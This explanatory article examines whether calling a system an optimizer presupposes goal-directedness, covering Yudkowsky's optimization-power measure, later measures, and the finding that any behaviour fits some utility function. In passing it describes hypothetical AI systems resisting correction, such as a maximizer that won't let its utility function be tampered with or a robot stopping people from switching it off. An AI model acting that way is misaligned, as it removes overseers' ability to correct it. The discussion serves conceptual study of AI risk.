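# Whether calling a system an optimizer presupposes goal-directedness

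## What do "optimizer" and "goal-directed" mean, and why does the difference matter?

To optimize something is to make it as good as possible by some standard. An optimizer is whatever does this, such as a computer program, an engineer or, on some accounts, natural selection. A system is goal-directed if it acts to reach a target, as a traveller does when changing trains to get home. People ordinarily treat the two ideas as linked, because people who optimize things usually do it on purpose. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) separated them in the 2000s. They wanted to discuss what a very capable machine might do to the world without first settling whether a machine can want anything, and the term "optimization process" seemed to make that possible. Researchers have argued since then over whether using the term avoids assuming goals or only gives them another name.

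### Algorithms, products and processes

In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that is given an objective function and a set of permitted answers, called the feasible region, and has to find the answer that makes the function as small or as large as possible. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), uses the example of computing the square root of two. The objective function to minimize is (x² − 2)², and any real number is a permitted answer. The function is never negative, and √2 is the only positive number at which it equals zero. A program can start from the guess x = 1, compute the slope there (−4), take a small step against the slope (to 1.004, if the step size is 0.001), and repeat until the slope is almost zero. We know what such a program is optimizing for because a programmer wrote down the objective before the program ran.

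A car is an optimized object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Toyota Corolla as an example in *Optimization* (2008). A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Even reshuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always break it. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target among the possible arrangements. The car itself does not search for a better arrangement of its parts, and its quality is evidence about its makers.

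The makers, along with their drawings and test tracks, form an optimization process, meaning a process that brings about outcomes which rank high on some ordering and would be improbable without it. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) counts both natural selection, which produced cats, and human intelligence, which produced cars, as optimization processes. He said "process" because whatever does the optimizing need not be a single, clearly bounded thing. In a reply to a reader of *Optimization*, he pointed out that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of people. Many later authors use "optimizer" for the same idea, though some reserve the word for systems that carry out a search internally.

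A product of optimization can also be an optimizer. Natural selection produced cats, and a cat's brain does a little optimizing of its own, though what the cat learns is lost when it dies. Natural selection also produced humans, who optimize on a far larger scale. A trained AI model is the product of an optimization algorithm, the training program, but that doesn't settle whether the model is itself an optimizer.

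### Why Yudkowsky wanted a word without a mind in it

The term is older than the 2008 essays. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a benevolent superintelligence should do, warned readers that he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" when "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, blamed anthropomorphism for misleading people about any optimization process that is not human. *Really powerful optimization process*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online community that grew up around his essays, explains that the term avoids the human connotations "artificial intelligence" can have, since a machine that was neither human-like nor sentient could still change the future drastically and precisely.

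*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky came to the general idea. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and with only those two examples he saw a dichotomy between foresight and blindness. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that neither planned nor selected. The device worked by a physical effect across time, in which event C had to happen, so the earlier event B that led to it had to happen, and so did A before that. It still narrowed the range of possible futures, as an intelligence does. From these three examples, he generalized to any process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

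He thought "goal" was the wrong word for this because a goal is "a mentalistic object", and electrons have no goals. People who hear the word picture an agent that wants things. They then make claims that make sense only for such an agent, such as that it might have the wisdom to judge between its goals, need free will to choose a plan, or realize that its goals were not what its programmers meant. None of these claims means much when applied to the fictional device.

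*Optimization* also makes the practical point that insisting an AI is mechanical and so "not really intelligent" helps nobody if the AI is carrying out a sequence of actions that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky gave up less than the remark about electrons suggests. He stopped picturing an optimizer as a creature that wants things, but he still described it as having a target. A few paragraphs after the remark, *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes an optimizer that takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions, using a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. With a different utility function, the machine would steer toward different outcomes. *Optimization*, from the same month, recommends treating a process as optimizing when thinking about "its goals" makes it easier to predict.

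### Four senses of "goal-directed"

Whether an optimization process is "goal-directed" depends on how much the term requires. Authors use it in at least four senses, listed here from least to most demanding.

1. *End state.* The system ends up in a state, or a set of states, that one can describe. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page, calls this implicit goal-directedness and gives simple reinforcement learning agents as an example. Such an agent learns from rewards which action to take in which situation. Its actions may bring the environment to the same state again and again although nothing inside the agent stands for that state.

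2. *Prediction.* An observer predicts the system best by naming a target. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A player facing it can be confident that it will win and have no idea which moves it will make. Billiard balls are the other way round: to know where they will stop, one normally has to work through every collision. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a whole account of belief and desire on this kind of prediction.)

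3. *Adjustment.* The system would change its behaviour if reaching the target required it. A commuter who finds the road closed takes another road. Suppose an electrician wires a heater backwards, so that switching it on cools the room. A householder would soon work out what had happened and leave it off. A simple thermostat would go on switching it on, and the room would get colder. This sense concerns circumstances that may never arise.

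4. *Representation.* The system contains something that stands for the target and guides what it does. A delivery robot has an address in memory; change the address and it drives to a different house. An address painted on its side would not count, since repainting it would change nothing about the route. LessWrong calls this explicit goal-directedness.

The senses are ordered by how much a speaker claims about the system, but a system can fit a stronger sense without fitting a weaker one. For example, a delivery robot with an address in memory and a flat battery represents a target but never reaches it, and a beginner at chess can aim for checkmate and still lose.

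The different senses also call for different evidence. Actual or hypothetical behaviour can settle whether a system fits the end-state, prediction or adjustment sense, as far as anything can, but the representation sense requires examining the system's internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that behavioural measures depend on prior formal assumptions about what goals and agents are, and that probes of the internals depend on assumptions about what the internal states mean.

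Seven examples come up repeatedly in the arguments over these senses:

- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, with nothing inside it that stands for the bottom.
- A thermostat holds a room near the temperature on its dial.
- A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but does nothing to get back on once somebody has unscrewed it.
- A liver keeps its owner alive and so able to earn, yet it sounds wrong to say that the liver is working to raise a bank balance.
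- A tree grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, although no separate part of it does the steering.
- A chess program aims at a win that its programmers defined, and an opponent can predict the win without predicting the moves.
- A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns in training to predict the next piece of a text. Whether the finished model has a target of its own is in dispute.

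### Orderings, utilities, coherence and persistence

A claim about a target can be vague or exact, and the exact versions draw on decision theory.

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee and coffee over water has one, even if nobody has written it down. Yudkowsky allows an ordering to be implicit in this way. Under natural selection, more efficient replicators spread, so an observer can rank them higher without assuming that selection has a mind.

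A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a commuter prefers a 25-minute journey to a 40-minute one, and a 40-minute journey to a 70-minute one. The train always takes 40 minutes, while the bus takes 25 on a good day and 70 on a bad one. The ranking alone doesn't determine which to catch. Suppose the three journeys have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, from shortest to longest. If good and bad days are equally likely, the bus has an average utility of 5 and the train 8, so the train is better. If nine days in ten are good, the bus averages 9 and is the better choice. This is why *Optimization* calls for a utility function, and not only a ranking, to judge how well a mind copes with uncertain outcomes. A utility function can also assign numbers to whole histories. For example,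 a holidaymaker may value a restful week, which depends on the whole week and not just on the last evening.

Having a utility function is a much stronger property than steering towards some outcomes. Roko argued in a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening* that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future, but not every such agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function. Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximizers either. He had already written in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that neither humans nor evolution have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

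A target is *coherent* if the ranking behind it contains no cycles or contradictions. For example, a tenant might prefer flat A to flat B for the rent, B to C for the space, and C to A for the view. This tenant could be led to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying a fee each time, and end up in the same flat with less money. But a person's choices can change without their preferences forming a cycle. One reader of *Optimization* imagined a jailer who comes round every few hours offering food, water or a good book. A sensible prisoner will vary their choice, because a person who has just eaten gets less from a second meal.

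A target is *persistent* if it stays the same across times and situations. Someone who saves for a house every month for ten years, through two changes of job, has a persistent target. The target isn't persistent if someone resolves in January to run a marathon and switches in February to learning the piano, even if each plan was coherent. A target can also be persistent without being coherent, since the tenant could keep the same circular tastes for life.

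### Three things "presuppose" can mean

The claim that "optimizer" presupposes a goal may be about the meaning of the word: calling something an optimizer implies that it has a goal, just as calling a man a widower implies that he was once married. In the end-state sense, this is nearly true by definition, because an optimization process brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering, and those outcomes can serve as the target. In the representation sense, it is false, at least for anyone who counts natural selection as an optimization process, because no gene pool contains a representation of the efficient replicator.

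The claim may instead be that nobody can measure how strongly a system optimizes without specifying a target. Yudkowsky's measure, optimization power, depends on how few of the possible outcomes rank at least as high as the actual one, so it needs a ranking. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for causal models and for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of step-by-step choice. That measure is also relative, either to a known utility function, a class of candidate functions, or a set of variables. This doesn't imply that the system itself holds a goal, because the target can belong to the measurement rather than the system, just as a surveyor needs a reference level such as sea level to state a mountain's height.

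The difference matters most for arguments for AI risk, which may need to show more than that a system is an optimizer. *Optimization* calls the notion of a powerful optimization process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Xu and Rivera argue in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that before asking whether AI systems will pursue unintended goals, one has to ask whether they will behave in a coherent and goal-directed manner.

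These positions conflict less than they seem to, because there is more than one argument for risk. In 2004, Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out the human species included a self-modifying system with no constant target, such as directed evolution, which would be powerful enough to do it. But the same document contains the argument that a self-modifying maximizer with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". That argument applies only if the system has a lasting target and a ranking consistent enough to protect. Showing only that an AI system is a powerful optimization process therefore establishes that it could do great damage, but not that it would resist correction.

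## Did the 2008 definition of optimization assume a coherent and lasting target?

Yudkowsky proposed a numerical measure of optimization in *Optimization* in September 2008 and explained it at greater length a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His formula requires a ranking of outcomes that has no cycles, so it assumes a coherent target. It doesn't assume a lasting one, because it scores a single outcome. Whether the target lasts matters when the ranking is unknown and an observer has to infer it from the system's behavior.

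### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Take all the outcomes that could have happened, count those that rank at least as high as the one that did happen, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

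Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been as good, so a process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that covers about one in a million of the possible outcomes. When outcomes vary continuously, as the positions of a ball do, they can't be counted, so the formula needs a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to regions of possibilities.

Suppose a radio has 1,024 channels, all equally likely in advance, and a tuning device stops at the one with the fourth-clearest reception. Four of the 1,024 channels, or 1 in 256, are at least that clear, so the device scores 8 bits. Now suppose the owner wants static to fall asleep to and ranks the channels in reverse. The same channel is now fourth from the bottom, so 1,021 of the 1,024 channels are at least as good, and the device scores about 0.004 bits.

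The device did the same thing in both cases. The ranking is an input to the formula, and *Measuring Optimization Power* lists the ranking and the measure as the two things a person must have before calculating anything.

### Choosing the ranking afterwards

An observer who is free to choose the ranking can choose it after seeing the outcome. If the radio stops at channel 613, which has mediocre reception, the observer can choose a ranking with channel 613 at the top. Only one of the 1,024 channels, 613 itself, then ranks that high, so the device scores 10 bits, the highest possible score. The observer could do the same for any other channel.

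Yudkowsky himself raised the problem of how anyone can know that a mind didn't want the exact random-looking string that 30 coin flips produced. Any particular string has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who allows any exact string as a target would have to credit every run of 30 flips with 30 bits of optimization.

Whatever a system does, one could say that it was optimizing strongly for the state it ended in. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, treats this as a paradox that must be resolved before accepting the measure as a good model of optimization. The problem is worse when states vary continuously, because a single point then takes up none of the space and the score is infinite.

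Robin Hanson, the economist who founded the blog where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, made the general objection in a comment on *Optimization*. Without a narrow enough prior (starting assumptions about which preferences are likely), he wrote, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. One reply to Hanson was that a belief about a system's preferences is worth having only if it predicts outcomes in advance, or at least makes some more surprising than others. A ranking invented after the radio has stopped at channel 613, to fit that result, fails this test.

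### What it costs to name a target

Yudkowsky's remedy was minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor. In this approach, one person has to send another a record of some events in as few bits as possible. The sender can list the events one by one, or first send an explanation and then only the details it leaves open. An explanation is worth having if it makes the whole message shorter, even counting the bits needed to state it.

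Identifying one channel among 1,024 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the radio stops at channel 613 on a single night, listing the event takes 10 bits. Saying "the device aims for channel 613" instead also takes 10 bits, so it saves nothing. If the radio stops at channel 613 on five nights running, the list takes 50 bits, while naming the target still takes 10, which saves 40 bits. But if the radio stops at a different channel each night, naming the five targets also takes 50 bits, so in this example attributing a target to the radio shortens the description only when the target persists.

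The observer needs a little more evidence than this. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky compares evidence to fuel. An observer uses some of it to establish that an optimizer exists, some to infer its target and some to infer its power, and makes an "epistemic profit" only if there is evidence left over. Suppose it takes 5 bits to establish the tuning device's existence and power. The observer is then 5 bits short after one night at channel 613, but has a profit of 5 bits after two nights and 35 after five.

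Profit alone isn't enough, because the dial could be stuck. "The dial is stuck at 613" is as short as "the device aims for 613" and predicts the same five nights. Similarly, Yudkowsky saw no reason to say that a coin that always comes up heads wants to do so. He therefore added the condition that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. He thought describing a system as an optimizer works better when people can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final outcome. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the test therefore depends partly on what the observer knows.

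A reader of the same essay pointed out another problem with using the score as evidence. The score measures how unlikely chance was to do *this well or better*, but someone weighing two hypotheses needs to know how likely each made the actual result. For example, a page of typing with 200 errors scores many bits because it is far better than random key presses. The page is also strong evidence that no professional typist produced it, since a professional would have done much better. An observer therefore needs some expectation of how powerful the supposed optimizer is as well as what it aims for.

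Persistence isn't the only thing that can justify positing a target, though. Altair resolves his paradox with an analogy to coin flips. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million attempts, but any other particular sequence of 20 flips is just as rare. Twenty heads is suspicious because it has a plausible rival explanation. Suppose that one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. After 20 heads, the coin is about 105 times as likely to be rigged as fair. One could also imagine a coin rigged to give a particular jumbled sequence. But there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and if the same 1 in 10,000 is the combined chance of a coin rigged for any one of them, the odds after the flips are still about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

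Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, to decide which targets deserve a higher starting probability. A program that prints 20 heads is very short, and so is one that prints the binary digits of pi, even though those digits look random to almost everyone. Someone who recognized them in a long run of coin flips would rightly stop believing that the coin was fair.

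So a target that is easy to describe can shorten the message after a single night. If the radio stops at the clearest of its 1,024 channels, "the clearest" might take only four bits to convey, six fewer than the channel number. A target can also move, provided that it follows a simple rule. A device that starts at 613 and goes one channel higher each night takes only a few more bits to describe than one that always returns to 613. The message-length test requires the target to follow some regular pattern, and staying the same is the simplest one.

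### When preferences go round in circles

The formula depends on coherence more directly. *Optimization* gives an example from evolutionary biology, where one variant of a gene, or allele, can displace another in a population. Allele A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A, so the population can go from C to B to A and back to C indefinitely. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can interpret the system as optimizing while it is cycling this way.

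To score a population of A, one counts the alleles that rank at least as high as A. If rank depends only on head-to-head contests, these are A and C, or two out of three, which gives 0.58 bits. B and C each score 0.58 bits by the same reasoning, so the score never rises even though each replacement wins its contest. If victories carry over from one contest to the next, then B also ranks at least as high as A, because B beats C and C beats A. All three alleles then rank equally, and each scores zero.

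The cycle therefore does not count as optimization, but natural selection still can, since it may be improving an animal's eyesight while these alleles cycle. Yudkowsky had already conceded that neither humans nor evolution have consistent utility functions, so he needed coherence only over the outcomes being compared, not across everything a system does.

Lara Foster, a reader of the essay, thought the condition would exclude much of human life. She described a man who lives from day to day on the street and decides he would be better off secure. He takes a job, finds the work tiring, and keeps at it for the security he expects. When he has the money, he is bored and misses the uncertainty. He preferred being secure to working for security, and working to being insecure, but now he prefers being insecure to being secure.

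Other readers replied that the man was judging at different times and in different circumstances, or that he had been wrong about how much he would enjoy security. These replies are sensible, but they make the condition weaker than it looks. "Secure after years of danger" and "secure after years of boredom" become two different outcomes, and the cycle disappears. Adding enough detail about time and circumstance can remove any cycle this way, and ranking whole histories removes all of them at once. Yudkowsky himself allowed for this by exempting cycles whose intermediate states are valuable in their own right. The message-length test limits how much detail can be added, since every added circumstance makes the target longer to describe.

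A ranking can also be free of cycles and still be useless. A random ranking of the radio's 1,024 channels would be consistent, but it would take about 8,769 bits to write out, and an observer who had seen the first 500 places would have no idea which of the remaining channels came next.

*Measuring Optimization Power* makes this point with a physical example. Suppose a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world is saved. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. This is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not about the photon. If their preferences depended on every photon as much as on the switch, they would have nowhere harmless to put the disorder, and Yudkowsky concluded that "optimization will prove futile if you have maxentropy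 preferences". A usable preference ranking therefore needs some pattern as well as consistency.

### How long a target has to last

Yudkowsky made persistence a condition in his replies to readers of *Optimization*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, complained that the measure gave huge scores to trivial programs. A simple program can find the lowest point of a smooth bowl by moving downhill, and making the bowl bigger raises the score without making the problem harder. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of a problem, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used are separate quantities. He said that whether he would call something an optimization process at all depended on whether it achieved the "same goal" across multiple occasions, conditions and starting points.

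He gave his reason in the same exchange. If a system reaches its end by one chain of causes, and a nudge anywhere along the chain would send it somewhere else, there is no point in saying that the system has a goal, because one might as well describe the chain.

This leaves open how long a target must last. Another reply to Hanson proposed a modest standard: most things people find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that are stable for longer than the period over which people repeatedly observe them. A taxi driver meets this standard. Someone who follows the taxi for half an hour can work out where it is going from its turns, because the destination stays the same for the whole trip. After the passenger gets out, the driver has a new destination, and knowing the old one doesn't help predict the new one.

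That is enough persistence to call the taxi an optimizer during the trip, but the argument that a machine won't let anyone tamper with its utility function requires a permanent target. The reply to Hanson doesn't show that an optimizer's target is permanent, and there is no sign that its writer meant it to.

The reply also noted that members of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences, so an observer can learn about one by watching others. A later comment questioned how far this extends, arguing that people's ideas of what intelligent beings should prefer come from their own preferences, and that anyone speculating about alien or artificial minds would need to justify applying those ideas to them.

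Roko, the commenter who had separated acting toward some kind of future from maximizing a utility function, also questioned whether the target would last. He argued that an optimization process works over a fixed set of possible states, but a mind that becomes much more intelligent will come to think in terms of states it couldn't previously describe. Yudkowsky replied that such a mind would be finding new paths to the same goals. He gave the example of people who dig miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes, who are pursuing the same result as a candle-maker by means the candle-maker never suspected. He set aside the problem of what happens when the categories used to frame a goal turn out to be unnatural. Roko answered that adults value many things that a three-year-old cannot express, such as fine literature and mathematical elegance.

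The candles show that a target can survive a large increase in knowledge, but the example of the three-year-old shows that it doesn't have to. Roko drew the consequence in a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He accepted that a utility maximizer wouldn't knowingly change its own utility function, but he had seen no evidence that minds that modify themselves tend to become utility maximizers.

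### Whether goals came back under another name

Much of the case against Yudkowsky comes from his own wording. In *Optimization*, he introduced the formula as a way "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process". He called the ranking a preference ordering, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that people typically attribute preferences to agents. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he rejected "goal" because electrons have none, but shortly afterward he imagined an optimizer with a utility function "in the middle", even though electrons have no utility functions either.

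The replacement is also stricter than what it replaced, since a person can have the goal of getting home without assigning a number to every hour of arrival. Some readers understood the new vocabulary in this stricter sense. In a comment on the essay, for example, Roko uses "rational economic agent", "Bayesian utility maximizer" and "optimization process" interchangeably, while arguing that many minds don't fit that description.

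In Yudkowsky's defence, he said that cycles don't count as optimization, that the attribution has to shorten the message, and that the system has to reach the same goal more than once. These conditions are in the text, so they aren't hidden assumptions.

Yudkowsky also allowed the ordering to be implicit, as it is in natural selection. *Order-theoretic optimization* takes the idea further and warns that a system can optimize without containing an optimizer, in which case there is "no one" to say what is better or worse. The utility function in the middle belonged to a machine, which is only one kind of optimizer. Yudkowsky's word "process" also covers natural selection and whole economies, which have no middle that could hold a utility function.

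An observer also does not need to know what a system is ultimately for. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry huge currents at high temperatures. A human engineer would recognize an extraordinarily good solution to the problem of moving electricity without knowing what the aliens used it for. The engineer is still ranking cables by how well they carry current, so the reasoning does assume a target for the cable, though not one for the aliens.

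The defence refutes the charge that Yudkowsky covertly assumed that every optimizer has a mind. But it shows only that he made coherence and persistence conditions for using the word "optimization", which doesn't establish that any given machine has a coherent and lasting target. If a machine's choices went in circles, the 2008 definition would imply that the machine wasn't optimizing in that respect. It would give no reason to think the machine had a hidden consistent goal.

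### Later repairs to the measure

Several people have tried to improve the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and a co-author, 2023) starts by replacing the count of outcomes with a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Optimization power then depends on the default chance of an outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved. Suppose the radio's dial is loose and slips to one of the four clearest channels half the time on its own. A device that stops at the fourth-clearest channel now scores 1 bit instead of 8. If an action's result is uncertain, the score averages over the possible results.

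This fixes a fault, since nobody should get credit for what would have happened anyway. But it adds another input, and readers of the proposal doubted that anyone could supply it. One objected that nothing would surprise a person who knew everything, so to that person nothing would be an optimizer. Altair replied that the surprise is relative to the belief that no optimizer is present, and a well-informed observer can still calculate it. Another reader thought that choosing the default was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but including that in the default distribution requires already knowing how hard each task is, which is close to what the proposal was supposed to measure.

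MacDermott and the co-author also tried to use utilities instead of ranks. They reasoned that the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. But the numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change a person's choices, so it shouldn't change the score either.

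Their candidate formula subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Suppose the commuter's three possible journeys from the earlier example, with utilities of 10, 8 and 0, are equally likely by default. The fastest journey supplies 10 of the 18 units, which gives about 0.85 bits. If the list also includes a thousand-year journey with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening, the fastest journey's score rises to about 1.58 bits, although nothing about the commute has changed. They rejected the formula because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome. Another flaw is that the second-best of three outcomes scores zero, however good it is, unless a fourth outcome is added to the list.

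They also examined a proposal by John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, which converts a utility function into a probability distribution that gives better outcomes higher probability. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to making the world's description as short as possible, using a code based on that distribution. The equivalence is exact but doesn't provide a scale. An action that adds 2 units of utility gains 2 bits, and doubling all the utilities turns those 2 bits into 4 without changing any choice.

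Altair doubts that a measure of optimization needs utilities. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he reserved them for agents, which have to choose between gambles. Natural selection doesn't make such choices, because it produces many variants and some of them die. On this view, optimization requires only an ordering.

But an ordering of states doesn't determine how to score a sequence of them. A system may rise in the ranking, fall, and rise again, and its positions can't be meaningfully averaged without numerical values. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one can only select a position from the sequence, such as the lowest or the median, and that this choice is another free parameter. The problem is most serious for persistence, because a system that reaches its target briefly and one that stays there can get the same score or very different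 ones, depending on which position is selected.

All of these repairs still start from a ranking, or from a utility function that contains one. The obvious way to avoid supplying the ranking from outside is to infer it from the system's behaviour. One reader of MacDermott and a co-author considered a ball on a hillside that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. One could assign utilities to the holes in those proportions. But the reader noted that measuring how well the ball optimizes by a standard taken from what it usually does "gets a bit circular".

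## Can any behaviour be described as optimizing something?

An observer who infers a system's ranking from its behaviour can always find one that puts what the system did at the top, as with the radio at channel 613. Unless something limits the choice of ranking, "it maximizes some utility function" is true of everything, including rocks, and so doesn't distinguish optimizers from other systems. This matters because one well-known argument for expecting dangerous AI depends on the claim that advanced systems will maximize expected utility.

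### A program that alternates between two states

The problem came up in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* in September 2008. Roko had said that some minds are not utility maximizers, and a reader named Richard asked for an example. Roko imagined a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that outputs A, then B, and repeats. He said this program maximizes nothing. By contrast, a program that outputs A and stops maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to A and 0 to B.

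Shane Legg asked why the first program shouldn't also have a utility function, one that gives 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. Richard turned this into a formula that scores the states in pairs, giving two points for B followed by A, one point if only one of the two is in the right place, and none otherwise.

The formula suits Roko's program only if the world was in state B before the program started. If the sequence begins with A, every pair is A followed by B, and the program gets the lowest possible score. Richard would then have to swap the letters, and he could only tell which version to use by looking at what the program does.

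Roko replied that he had meant utility functions that assign numbers to states of the universe. He agreed that if utility functions can assign numbers to whole histories, every agent is trivially a utility maximizer.

### The general construction

Rohin Shah, a researcher on AI alignment, set out the general version in 2018, noting that others had used it before him. It works like this:

1. Take the system's policy, which is a complete account of what the system would do after every possible history of observations and actions.
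2. After each history *h*, give utility 1 to the action the policy selects and 0 to every other action. In symbols, U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the utility over time. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no system can get more than that.

The system therefore maximizes U, whatever its policy was. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximizes its own U, but it is not trying to twitch as much as possible. A robot that was trying to might stop people from switching it off, since it can't twitch without power. Shah's robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors, with nothing in it working to keep it twitching.

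The construction needs a small repair if the robot's time can run out. Suppose the battery lasts for three twitches, but the robot could spend its first step plugging itself in and then twitch nine times. Twitching from the start scores 3, but plugging in first scores 9, because the policy also calls for twitching after that history. The robot that only twitches therefore no longer has the best score. A co-author of an earlier paper that used the construction fixed this by giving the system 0 at every step after it departs from its policy, so that plugging in first scores 0.

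One reader of Shah's essay had been calling the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

A function that assigns zero to everything is even simpler and also works, because no action is then better than any other and whatever the system does is optimal. This is a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from behaviour what reward someone is pursuing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for the general problem that the same behaviour fits many reward functions.

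### Limiting utility to outcomes

Roko's restriction to states excludes the alternating program only if A and B differ in value, because the program would then do better to stay at the more valuable state. If A and B are worth the same, alternating is as good as anything else. The restriction therefore needs a second rule against utility functions that are indifferent to everything.

Limiting utility to states also excludes too much. Another commenter, Carl, asked Roko who had ever proposed this, since the standard frameworks use histories. A hedonistic utilitarian, for example, can't value a snapshot of the universe, because pleasure takes time. Legg added that any textbook on reinforcement learning has examples of utility defined over histories. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays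 to fly home. Judged by where they end up, they have lost money for nothing, but they wanted to spend time in Paris, and nobody would call that irrational.

The person describing the system also chooses what counts as a state, and what the restriction to functions of states excludes depends on that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can encode the whole history. If Roko's universe contained a clock, its states would be "A at step 1", "B at step 2" and so on, and a function of states could reward alternation.

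### Preferring simple goals

A more promising idea is to allow utility functions over histories but prefer simple ones, as the message-length test does. Most of the functions that Shah's construction allows are very complicated. A system that responded arbitrarily to every possible run of 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The co-author who repaired the construction argued from this kind of limit that real intelligent systems must be more orderly, and so probably somewhat goal-directed. Shah replied that the randomly twitching robot can still be built. Physical limits therefore rule out most arbitrary policies but not the simple, aimless ones.

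Armstrong and Mindermann found a deeper difficulty, which arises when the system may be irrational. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

Suppose a commuter usually catches the 8.15 train but sometimes oversleeps and misses it. At least four explanations fit:

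- She wants to catch the train, and sometimes oversleeps.
- She wants nothing, and goes through this routine regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, oversleeping included, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to miss the train, but she pursues any aim in the way a sensible, sleepy person would pursue its opposite.

All four predict the same behaviour each morning. More observation won't distinguish them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

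A preference for simplicity, which they measure by Kolmogorov complexity, as Altair does, will not settle which explanation is right either. The shortest program for the first explanation contains the commuter's aim and her way of planning, so a few extra instructions will compute her behaviour from it. A few more will turn that behaviour into a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she did and 0 for anything else. The third explanation can therefore be only slightly longer than the first. The second is just as easy to construct, and the fourth only adds a couple of minus signs to the first.

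The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the first explanation and all the others are very long, but choosing that language would amount to choosing that explanation in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is usually much longer than the trivial ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of their behaviour has to quantify this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A trivial explanation, such as that they want to do exactly what they do, can leave out these details. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, always choosing the simplest explanation would lead to the wrong one.

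The mistake could be serious, because an assistant that settled on the fourth explanation would hide the commuter's alarm clock. People avoid it because they start with what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", beliefs about which aims are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Anyone who sees a woman running towards a train assumes she wants to catch it. They can't have learned this from behaviour alone, because the behaviour fits the opposite assumption equally well.

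### Requiring a prediction

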